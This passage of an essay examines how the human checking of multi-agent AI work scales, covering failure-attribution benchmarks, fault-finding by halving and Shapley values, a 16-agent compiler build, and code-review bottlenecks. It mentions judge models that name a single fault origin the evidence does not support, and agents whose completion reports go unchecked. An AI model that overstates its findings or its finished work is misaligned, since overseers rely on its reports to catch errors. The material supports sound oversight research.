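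Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the blame among the modules, which none of these methods does. If the new modules replace the old ones in random order, and the system keeps failing once it has failed, a module's Shapley value is the chance that the failure begins when that module is added. In a conflict between invoicing and tax, the failure begins when the second of the two is added, so each gets one half and the other 62 modules get zero. Calculating the values exactly generally requires knowing whether the system works with each of the 2^*k* possible subsets of new modules.

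| Method | Runs for 16 parts | Runs for 64 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Halving, one faulty part | 4 | 6 |
| Halving twice, one conflicting pair | 8 | 12 |
| Delta debugging, worst case | hundreds | thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | 65,536 | about 18 billion billion |

Sampling makes Shapley values practical to compute. About 740 random orders are enough to estimate one module's value to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence, however many modules there are. That takes 1,480 runs, one with the module and one without it for each order. But the values measure each module's effect on the outcome, which can differ from its share of the blame. If the written contract said that credits to sales exclude tax, the company would probably hold the invoicing provider fully responsible and ignore the equal split.

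The total time also depends on how long each run takes. If a run takes time proportional to *k*, the total time for halving grows as *k* log *k*, as it does for covering arrays.

### When a failure doesn't repeat

Agents often behave differently on a second run, so one successful run doesn't show that the modules in it work. If a faulty module makes the system fail in only 30 percent of runs, the tester needs nine successful runs in a row to rule out the fault with 95 percent confidence. To be 95 percent sure of all six halvings together, the tester needs up to 14 runs per halving, or up to 84 runs instead of six.

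The search takes more runs if tasks sometimes fail for unrelated reasons. If they fail 20 percent of the time without the faulty module and 50 percent with it, each halving takes about 25 runs to keep the false positive and false negative rates near 5 percent. As with tests for conflicts between agents, these repetitions multiply the number of runs but hardly change how fast it grows with *k*.

Restoring a saved state doesn't reliably remove randomness from a rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which some tool calls fail at random. They restored each state and let a fixed program, with no language model, continue the run. The restored states were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools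 failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 percent of the time.

The saved states had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, all 24 continuations matched. A developer who only compared copies restored from the same state, or only looked at final grades, would have missed the problem, because the five copies agreed with each other throughout and the grade never changed in these tests. If exact replay is unavailable, as it may be with a model hosted by another company, the developer has to compare failure rates over many runs.

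### Sixteen agents and one compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes a project whose agents got stuck until they had a way to locate faults. Its author, Carlini, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns C source code into machine code. No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a problem by writing a file into a shared folder, solved it, merged its changes with the others' and picked another.

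At first, the checking relied mostly on existing compiler test suites. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Carlini kept the test output to a few lines, with each error and its reason on the same line, because long logs distracted the agents. The agents could also run a random sample of 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so the agent could tell whether its own change had broken something, and the agents' samples together covered every file. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that blocked such changes.

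This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system. The kernel either worked or didn't, so the test gave them only one failure to work on. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that could already build the kernel. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, none of the files built by the agents' compiler had caused the fault. If it failed, the program switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. If one file out of 4,096 compiled wrongly, repeated halving would find it in 12 builds.

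The random choice also gave the agents different work. Suppose 16 files compile wrongly and each agent tests a random sixteenth of the kernel. An agent's share then contains, on average, one of those files, and most agents have a bug of their own to fix.

After the agents had fixed these files, some pairs still failed together, even though each file worked when GCC compiled the other. The agents needed an extra stage of testing, using delta debugging, to find these pairs.

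The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code and builds a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, although on one of them it still needs GCC for one early stage of startup. Carlini doesn't say how much of the money went into locating faults, but he says he spent most of his own effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

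Failures were unusually easy to trace in this project because GCC could compile any file in place of the new compiler, and a build gives the same result each time. Carlini had to find only the faulty file, since any of the 16 agents could repair it. A buyer paying 16 separate providers would also need to know whose agent had written the responsible code.

### Having a model read the log

If there is no stand-in for each part, someone can still read the record of what the agents did and judge where they went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed giving this job to language models and built a benchmark for it called Who&When. The model has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the step where that agent made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the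 earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. If several errors qualify, the model has to name the earliest.

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 systems, all on questions that require web research or work with files. An algorithm assembled 126 of those systems, one small team per question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed team of five agents. It produced 58 of the failures, with logs of up to 130 steps.

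Labeling the failures took three experts a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes revisit websites to check whether the information had been available. Even so, they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels before discussing them.

Averaged over both subsets, GPT-4o did best at identifying the agent when it was shown the whole log at once. It was right 53.5 percent of the time, but it found the right step only about 9 percent of the time. Showing it one step at a time gave the best result for the step, 14.2 percent, but it then identified the right agent only 32 percent of the time. A random guess, averaged the same way, would find the right step about 12 percent of the time.

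The methods also use different numbers of tokens. On the hand-crafted subset, reading the log once took 17,106 tokens. Asking the model which half contained the mistake, then which quarter, and so on took 34,659. That is about twice as many, as expected when each reading covers half as much as the one before. Going through the log step by step took 87,720 tokens. If the model rereads the earlier steps at each new one, the number of tokens grows with the square of the log's length.

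Accuracy fell as logs got longer. In the longest logs, between 93 and 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. With reruns, searching by halves is guaranteed to find the fault because each test run shows which half contains it. Here the model only guesses which half, and one wrong guess discards the right answer.

Such judgments can still be useful in aggregate. Across all the hand-crafted failures, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive mistake. That may be all a company needs to decide which agent to improve, but to withhold payment from a provider over a single failure, it needs the judgment about that failure to be right.

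### What newer benchmarks and models show

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 percent of Who&When cases. Its own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three other sets of runs and includes each agent's inputs and settings. An AI agent that could search these records named the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. With only the outputs, it scored about 54 and 17 percent. In both conditions it was given the correct answer to the original task, which a company often won't have. With the full records but without that answer, it scored 59.1 and 26.1 percent.

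Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead shorten the record that the judging method reads, in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. Their program, DuoTrace, learns from successful runs what ordinary steps look like. It selects the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run, along with the steps directly connected to them, and passes these to a judging method. Combined with a method called CORRECT, DuoTrace identified the right agent in 72.3 percent of the Who&When failures and the right step in 50.0 percent. CORRECT alone scored 62.5 and 41.9 percent, and a method that uses Shapley values scored 51.1 and 30.4 percent.

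Accuracy averaged 50 percent but differed widely between the subsets. DuoTrace with CORRECT found the right step in 58.7 percent of the short, algorithm-generated logs but only 31.0 percent (18 of 58) of the hand-crafted ones.

Results also vary with the model that does the judging. When Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran CORRECT with the small model Qwen3.5-9B in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, it found the right step in 29.1 percent of the generated logs and 3.5 percent of the hand-crafted ones. With the same model, their own method, SOAP, found it in 47.6 percent of the generated logs and 34.5 percent of the hand-crafted ones, although their hand-crafted test sets had only 29 failures.

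*When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on several benchmarks under the same conditions. Each cell gives the percentage of cases in which the model identified the right agent, then the percentage in which it identified the right step.

| Model | Who&When, hand-crafted | Who&When, generated | Who&When Pro | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
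| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60 / 12 | 68 / 18 | 48 / 62 | 35 / 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 / 10 | 66 / 22 | 62 / 70 | 57 / 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 47 / 3 | 45 / 11 | 40 / 53 | 49 / 26 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 / 10 | 63 / 17 | 51 / 60 | 52 / 28 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50 / 12 | 64 / 11 | 65 / 72 | 47 / 32 |
| CoEvo-RSI | 68 / 29 | 62 / 45 | 69 / 57 | 71 / 29 |

Su and colleagues' own system, CoEvo-RSI, is a small model that they trained for this job together with the software around it. The other five had no special training. On Who&When, all five named the right agent far more often than the right step, so a developer would know which agent's work to examine but not which step caused the failure.

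On Who&When Pro, the models did the opposite. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro took successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed. An artificial error in an otherwise successful run may be easier to spot than a natural one. It's less clear why the models named the wrong agent after spotting the error, since exactly one agent is responsible for each labeled step.

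Bigger models aren't reliably better at finding the step that caused a failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly identified that step in fewer of the generated logs than one with 0.5 billion. On the hand-crafted logs, commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller ones.

Machine attribution is cheap. Su and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged all 184 Who&When failures for $3.55, or about two cents each, and that CoEvo-RSI did so for a total of 16 cents. But if a judge identifies the wrong agent in a third of cases, someone still has to confirm its answer before acting on it. For hard cases, this check may take about as long as the 27 minutes the human experts needed.

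### Symptoms and last steps

Judges often blame a step that comes after the one that caused the failure. In one example from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends the rest of the run trying to recover. The failed attempts look worse than the click, so a judge that rates each step separately picks one of them. SOAP counters this by passing some of a step's suspicion back to the earlier steps it depends on.

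A tendency to pick visible symptoms could also explain why some judges do worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues report that a random guess finds the right step in 19 percent of the generated Who&When logs. Four of the five untrained models in the table scored below that.

On other data, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report this in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, which studied agents that serve customers of an airline or a shop. The rule probably did so well because of how the failures were labeled. In most of them the agent had given up, and the labelers by convention marked the point where it did so, which is near the end.

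Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to look for an action after which the agent could no longer have succeeded. They found such an action in only 66 of them, and on those 66 the last-step rule did little better than chance. They suggest subtracting the score of the best position-only rule from any reported accuracy. When they did this on 14 datasets from five benchmarks, several published systems kept a clear advantage. However, none of the methods they tested did better than the rule on failures where agents gave up.

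### Paying for the record

Finding the agent at fault also depends on what the company chose to record before the failure. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) plants faults that show up late. One component picks a valid reference to the wrong record, later components use that reference correctly, and the final check finds that the wrong record has changed. Similarly, a purchasing agent could choose the wrong supplier's code, and the payment agent would then pay that supplier correctly.

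With complete logs, five models found the origin of the fault in 33.8 to 97.2 percent of cases. Zhu and Pu then cut the logs down to the fields that common monitoring standards include. The models still scored at least 99.5 percent at detecting failures, on a measure that counts both missed failures and false alarms, but they found the origin in at most 0.5 percent of cases. When only the content of the decisions was missing, none of the models ever found the origin.

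A company pays for test runs and expert reading only after a failure, but it has to keep detailed logs of every task, since it doesn't know which ones will fail. The logs grow at least in proportion to the number of steps, and faster if every agent receives a copy of what the others wrote.

Zhu and Pu also built pairs of faults that start in different components but leave identical reduced logs, so the only correct answer is that the origin is unclear. Two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when instructed to check whether the evidence supported one. A provider that loses its fee because of such a judgment would have good reason to object.

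### Failures with more than one cause

The definition of a decisive error assumes that a single step can be blamed for a failure. The company can fix the extra $20 in the ledger by changing either module. Invoicing could stop crediting the tax to sales, or the tax module could stop posting tax that invoicing has already included. Both errors are decisive, so the Who&When rule assigns blame to whichever agent acted first.

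Other benchmarks would assign the blame differently. Suppose a reviewing agent was meant to check the heat pump price that left out installation. Under the Who&When rule, the blame falls on the agent that looked up the price. TraceElephant's annotators would blame the reviewer, because the report could still have been corrected until the reviewer missed the error. *CoLFA* (2026) describes a third benchmark, LongRCA, in which the blame goes to whoever gave the instruction if the instruction already contained the error. A coordinating agent would therefore be at fault if it had asked for "the price of the unit alone".

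For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs. The experts differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how to do the task. For example, one expert might count it as an error when agents start by writing code instead of searching the web, while another accepts either. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them, so a developer can start with the steps every expert marked.

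They also argue that models only appear to be bad at attribution because benchmarks accept a single answer. That is probably part of the explanation, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, also finds that researchers don't agree on what attribution should identify. But it can't be the whole explanation, because several models missed a large share of the errors that researchers planted themselves in Who&When Pro and TelemetrySuffBench.

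A written contract between the modules can settle some of these disputes without reruns, since a reviewer can see which module broke the contract. If every module kept to it and the task still failed, the contract has a gap, and the company may only be able to charge whoever wrote it.

### Testing a suspected cause

Replaying a run with one step corrected can show whether that step mattered. Chen and colleagues let an AI agent do this in TraceElephant, which comes with working copies of the systems that failed. The agent proposed likely steps from the log, reran the system from those points and checked what changed. It named the right step in 33.3 percent of cases, compared with 30.3 percent from the log alone. Its accuracy in naming the agent at fault rose by less than one percentage point.

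*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids the reruns. It traces how an error passed from step to step, narrows the candidates to at most four, and uses a model to judge whether repairing each one would have saved the task. On Who&When, it found the right step more often than the previous best method, by 3.45 percentage points on the hand-crafted logs and 4.40 points on the generated ones. This takes much less computation than running the system again, but the model only predicts the effect of each repair without testing it.

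Pakhomov and Nijkamp think a claim that an agent failed because of something earlier in the run needs a rerun with only that thing changed, or a method whose estimates others have tested against such reruns. They cite *ChainSWE*, in which agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 36.5 percent of bugs when they inherited the code as earlier agents had left it, and 58.9 percent when the researchers gave them a correct copy each time. Someone reading the logs could have guessed that inherited mistakes did harm, but could not have known how much.

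If the mistake changed something outside the conversation, the tester has to restore that too. Correcting the invoicing agent's message doesn't help if the ledger still contains its wrong entries. The tester also needs reruns without any change, to see how often the task would have succeeded anyway. Four suspects with 20 reruns each, plus 20 unchanged reruns, add up to 100 partial runs. That number doesn't rise with *k* as long as four suspects are enough, although each rerun of a wide task takes more work.

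When two corrections both work, a rerun can't show which one should have been made. For the $20 error, it would confirm that changing either module balances the ledger, but the company would still need the contract, or some other rule, to decide which provider should have done its work differently.

### How the cost changes with more agents

The benchmarks provide little evidence about tasks with many agents. The hand-crafted system in Who&When has five agents. In the generated systems, a random guess identifies the right agent 29 percent of the time, which suggests three or four agents per run. The studies measure how accuracy changes with the length of the log, but not with the number of agents on the same task.

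Log length gives a rough estimate of how the cost of attribution from logs grows with the number of agents, *k*. If every agent adds the same number of steps, the length of the log and the cost of reading it once both grow in proportion to *k*. Accuracy also falls as logs get longer, so keeping it constant would take repeated readings, better records or some reruns, and the total cost would grow faster than *k*. DuoTrace's filter always keeps a fifth of the steps, so it reduces the amount of reading, but that amount still grows in proportion to the length of the log.

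For the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes equations, that fifth would be about 540,000 of their 2.7 million messages. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 1,500 hours. Mathematicians can avoid most of that reading if a proof checker identifies the failed step, and they can then repair it without finding out which agent wrote it.

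## Can people keep up with the checking, and who answers for the result?

A company can leave much of the log reading and testing to machines, but people still have to say what they want, judge what no test covers and answer for the result. Liang argues that this human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, however good the agents become. Better agents would then reduce the human work needed for each part of a task, but a task twice as large would still need twice as much human work.

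### Four kinds of human effort

Liang treats a task as a series of *E* small decisions. In the heat pump report, these might include which statistics to trust and whether to count pumps that only heat water. If every country agent makes about the same number of decisions, *E* grows in proportion to *k*, so effort that is linear in *E* is also linear in *k*.

Human effort, *H*, is the work of specifying what one wants, verifying the output, correcting errors and splitting up the task. Liang gives each a constant cost per decision, so

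*H* = (ν + *x* + *y* + *z*)·*E*

Here ν (nu) measures how much the person has to specify. It is the share of decisions that are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants. If ν is 10 percent, the person has to explain 100 decisions out of 1,000.

Liang bases the verification cost, *x*, on the claim that any meaningful check has to inspect at least some fixed fraction of the output. For the correction cost, *y*, Liang assumes that small errors add up at random and move the work further from what the person intended. If the person tolerates a deviation ten times the typical error in one step, someone has to correct the work about every 100 steps. That makes ten corrections in 1,000 steps and 100 in 10,000. Liang offers no separate argument for *z*, the cost of splitting.

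In this model, Liang assumes that decisions are roughly independent, that a constant share of them is novel, and that verification work grows with the output. The other assumptions are that people know what they want before the work starts and that agents don't learn during a task. Liang concludes from these assumptions that human effort is either proportional to the size of the task or constant, with nothing in between.

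### A straight line by assumption

Liang openly assumes linearity and calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping", but presents the lack of a middle ground as a result derived from the model. That result follows directly from assuming that the effort per decision is constant, because a constant times *E* is proportional to *E* unless the constant is zero. Anything in between would require the effort per decision to fall as tasks get bigger. For example, if ν were 1/√*E*, a person would have to specify 10 decisions out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000.

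Liang's simulations don't add independent evidence, because the program assigns a fixed average effort to every decision. Across tasks with 10 to 5,000 decisions, effort grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of decisions, with an exponent between 0.999 and 1.004 for all four kinds of agent. In the setting with the fewest novel decisions, specification takes 0.1 units of effort per decision and verification takes 0.05. About 11.5 percent of decisions end in an error that takes two units to correct, which adds an average of 0.23. These add up to 0.38 units per decision, close to the simulation's result of 0.377.

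Liang also cites a trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks and took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. That fits the idea that explaining and checking can take more time than the AI saves. The trial doesn't show how human effort changes with the size of a task, which would require comparing small tasks with large ones.

For checking, the weakest premise is that someone must inspect a fixed fraction of the outputs. If a buyer tolerates some rate of errors, a sample of about 59 can be enough for a thousand outputs or a million, so the fraction to inspect falls towards zero as the total grows. Liang adds that learning how far to trust an agent takes experience in proportion to *E*. This is true if every decision has to be correct, because the permitted error rate then shrinks as *E* grows, but not if the buyer accepts a fixed error rate.

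Liang concedes that tests or formal proofs could make verification constant too. People would still have to write the specification, because a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the person wanted. Total human effort could therefore grow linearly even if checking didn't. That matters when planning a team's work, but *v(k)* covers only the checking.

Liang says the prediction most likely to be wrong is that there is no middle ground, and gives two ways it could fail. First, instructions can be hierarchical. A single instruction to give all prices in euros at 2025 values settles a decision in every chapter, so the number of instructions can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Second, agents can learn during the task. If the chance that an agent needs a decision explained were 1 for the first decision, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, a person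 would have to explain an average of about 7.5 decisions in a task of 1,000 and 9.8 in one of 10,000.

Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents learn, but says that current agents don't update their underlying model during a task. They may not need to, because an editor who corrects the currency in the chapter on Belgium can send the correction to the other 63 agents, and nobody has to explain it again. Sumner did much the same on the Bun port when he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing their output. Sharing corrections doesn't help with decisions that are new in every chapter, such as how to treat a subsidy that only Poland has.

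Even if total human hours grow linearly, elapsed time can grow more slowly. Liang's model divides the work among *n* people and adds coordination time that rises with *n*. At the best team size, elapsed time grows with the square root of *E*, so a task twice as large takes 41 percent longer, although total hours double. With the values Liang chose, the best team for a task of 5,000 decisions has 100 people without AI and 18 with the most capable agents. The best team is smaller with AI because each person produces more work that the others have to integrate.

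### A small difference in skill

Liang's verification cost is fixed, but people choose how carefully they check. Huang and colleagues model a worker who hands a task to an AI system with probability *d* and puts effort *s* into checking the result. The worker's expected cost is

(1 − *d*)·*C* + *d*·(*A* + *V(s)* + (1 − *p*)·φ(*s*)·*C*)

where *C* is the cost of doing the task by hand, *A* the cost of running the AI and *V(s)* the cost of checking. The AI is right with probability *p*, and φ(*s*) is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one. The last term is there because a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, so careful checking creates more work as well as taking time itself.

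For any given checking effort, the worker's net benefit is a straight line in *d*. A sloping line is highest at one of its ends, so the worker delegates either everything or nothing, and a tiny change in skill can move the worker from one to the other.

In the paper's main example, the worker gets 75 percent of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65 percent right. A success adds 8 to the worker's payoff, a failure subtracts 6, and checking with effort *s* subtracts *s*. The chance of catching an error is 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), where α is skill at checking. If doing a task by hand subtracts 1, a worker with a skill of 0.35 does everything by hand, while a worker with a skill of 0.36 delegates everything and checks with an effort of 0.76, where the maximum is 1.

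The second worker catches only about 35 percent of the AI's errors, so the share of tasks done right falls from 75 to 74.3 percent. The worker accepts this because their own costs fall from 1 to 0.88. The employer in the example cares more about failures and less about the worker's effort, so it is worse off. A better AI system can have the same effect, because it tempts people who are poor at checking to hand it work without checking the results at all.

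The abrupt switch depends on the model being linear in *d*. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of *d*, some workers delegate part of their work and the change becomes smooth. A company whose workers differ in skill would also see a gradual change overall, even if each worker switched suddenly.

The model hasn't been properly tested. Huang and colleagues fitted it to one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. The clinician got 17 completely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, which took about a third less time. The AI alone got 14 completely right. These differences are too small to mean much, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's parameters and don't claim that it validates the model.

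The model doesn't include the number of agents, but the worker's choice of whether to check carefully matters when a task has many of them. If each added agent makes checking take longer and the worker's reward stays the same, there may be a number of agents at which careful checking is no longer worth the worker's effort. Recorded checking time would then drop, and a manager might think that checking had become more efficient.

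### What a firm can afford to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, compares two costs for each task in the economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data accumulate. The cost of verifying it is

*w*·*t*/*S*

where *S* is the verifier's experience, *w* is the wage that such experience commands and *t* is the time it takes for the outcome to show whether the work was right. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment can take years to prove good or bad.

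An experienced verifier works faster but charges more. If someone with twice the experience needs half the time but charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50 percent more. The paper also warns that experts may become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that agents are taking over.

On this account, a task is safe to automate if the agent is cheaper than a person and the firm can afford to verify the result. If the agent is cheaper but the firm can't afford to verify its work, competition may push the firm to use it anyway. A script can immediately compare the sales figures in the heat pump report with official tables. An agent can produce advice to leave the Spanish market just as cheaply, but it might take five years to find out whether the advice was good.

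The paper measures the danger by the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. But the two shares can consist of different tasks. Suppose 60 tasks in 100 are cheap to automate and 60 are affordable to verify, but only 30 are both. The gap is zero, even though firms could automate 30 tasks that they can't afford to verify. A better measure would subtract only the tasks that meet both conditions.

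A budget is useful for judging growth, though. If each chapter of the heat pump report brings in $500 and takes $50 of an analyst's time to check, checking costs a tenth of revenue whether the report has ten chapters or 640. Linear growth is affordable as long as the value of the work grows just as fast. Klein and Wieczorek's requirement that checking grow sublinearly is stricter. The publisher has a problem if it can't hire enough analysts, if their wages rise, or if each chapter takes longer to check as the report gets bigger.

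### Three times the code, half again as many reviewers

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, they compared the change in each developer's output after the first recorded use of an AI tool with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same at that time. They estimate, in their main analysis, that AI use raised output by a factor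 of 1.46, but warn that the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use it.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company responded mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
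|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests approved without a comment stayed at about half. For the typical reviewer, the number of these approvals doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. A reviewer who writes nothing may still have read the code carefully and found no fault.

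Combining these figures gives rough estimates of the totals. The number of pull requests that received a written comment rose about 1.7-fold, nearly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A plot of commented reviews against the volume of code would show sublinear growth, but only because reviewers commented on a smaller share of the code.

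The missing reviews caused no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and bug fixes did not clearly rise in the two weeks after AI-written changes. Perhaps the missing reviews would rarely have caught anything important. The harm may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

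Individual reviews didn't get faster either. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Handling the added volume therefore meant either spending more reviewer time or giving each change less review.

The study is good evidence that people can fall behind on checking at a company where AI produces most of the code. It provides little evidence about how checking grows with the number of agents on a task, because it counts separate changes and doesn't record how many agents worked on each. It also covers only one company, which is unusual in placing no limits on its developers' use of AI.

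### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing users of AI tools with similar developers. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40 percent. The cumulative increase was 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with autonomous ones.

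The gains got smaller at each stage between writing code and people using it. Quartz (2026) reports that interactive tools increased lines written by 741 percent, code submitted for review by 65 percent and finished releases by 20 percent. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. For example, if both start with equal weight in the formula economists usually use for this, doubling AI effort without adding human effort raises output by 21 percent. Even unlimited AI effort can't raise it by more than 26 percent.

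You can't tell from the gap between code and releases how much time people spend checking, because review is only one possible bottleneck. People also have to decide what to build, agree on the design and prepare the release. A team could also put more changes into each release without releasing more often. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises companies to look for where people spend too much of their time.

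A company that runs short of reviewers can let work wait or check it less thoroughly. In He and colleagues' study of one company, the share of pull requests that were eventually merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent, so most of the extra code went in with less human review. A company that kept its old review standard might have had a long queue instead.

### Approving what nobody has understood

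Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that approval loses its meaning when decisions arrive faster than people can understand them. They call the rate at which decisions need approval *G* and the rate at which a person can properly verify them *H* (a different *H* from Liang's). Suppose an engineer can understand 20 code changes a day but receives 60. Company rules require the engineer to sign all 60, so the engineer starts to approve changes because the automatic tests have passed.

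If one of those changes later causes an outage, the engineer can point to the tests, and the people who run the tests can point to an agent's report that its work was complete. Everyone followed the procedure, but nobody both had the authority to approve the change and understood it well enough to take responsibility for it. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum.

They think more automatic tests make it worse, because looking at a passing test is quicker than looking at the code. The software company's figures partly fit this, since written comments became rarer as AI reviews became common. But the company moved reviewing to AI because people couldn't keep up, which may also be why comments declined. Some tests also reduce how much people need to understand. For example, a mathematician who has checked the statement of a theorem doesn't need to follow a proof that Lean has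 accepted.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue conceptually, without data, that past some threshold people can't preserve even part of their verification. That seems too strong, because the engineer could review 20 of the 60 changes properly instead of glancing at all of them, though nobody would understand the 40 that were let through.

Requiring fewer approvals doesn't solve the problem for a wide task. If it takes ten minutes to understand one module of the accounting system, understanding 64 takes almost 11 hours, whether the company asks for 64 approvals or one. A single approval makes *G* smaller, but it also makes *H* smaller because the decision takes so much longer to understand.

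The argument applies to organizations where every decision needs its own human approval and nobody is responsible for a group of decisions as a whole. Romanchuk and Bondar describe three options for such an organization. It can slow the agents to a pace people can follow. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, including the mistakes nobody found. Or it can let the system decide and accept liability as an organization, which they say abandons individual responsibility.

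Financial markets already use controls on a whole system. People can't review each high-frequency trade, and after the crash of May 2010 regulators introduced circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too sharply. The owner of the accounting system could similarly limit how much the agents may pay out in an hour. The limit would cap the loss before someone looks, though individual payments could still be wrong.

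### Smaller pieces and longer chains

Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting work into checkable pieces and requiring every agent that passes work on to verify the result and answer for it. This could spare people most of the checking. Suppose 64 agents do the work and each supervisor oversees at most four others. The 64 agents need 16 supervisors, those 16 need four more, and one person oversees the four. Checking everyone's work once takes 84 checks, or about 1.3 per working agent, and the person does four of them. With 256 working agents there would be 340 checks, but the person would still do four.

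Human checking can therefore stay constant while total checking grows linearly. But only the lowest supervisors examine the modules themselves. Everyone above them relies largely on records that someone else did so, and a signature on such a record shows who vouched for the work, not that they were right. By Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, the person at the top of a large tree would probably have authority without the capacity to verify.

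Splitting the task also creates work before the agents start. If it takes half an hour to write down what each piece should do and how to test it, 64 pieces take 32 hours. In Liang's terms, the company has replaced verification with specification and splitting. Agents could draft these tests, but someone would have to check that they test the right thing, and a test that fits one tax module may be useless for payroll.

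Some work includes judgments that no test can settle, even after the work is split into pieces. A company can check the rents, wages and past sales behind the advice to leave Spain, but the advice also depends on how rivals will respond and how much risk the owners want to take. Splitting the work separates those judgments from the facts, which makes it clearer what a person has to decide.

### Paying for mistakes instead of looking for them

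A buyer may not need anyone to review each item if someone else pays for the errors. Suppose a chapter of the heat pump report has a 1 percent chance of a serious error, and the publisher refunds $500 when a customer finds one. A review that costs $50 and catches 80 percent of errors saves an average of $4 in refunds, so the publisher should skip it and pay the refunds. If an error cost $50,000, the same review would save an average of $400 and be worth buying. Total refunds grow in proportion to the number of chapters, but paying them doesn't take up an expert's time. The publisher could check a random sample now and then to see whether the error rate was still about 1 percent.

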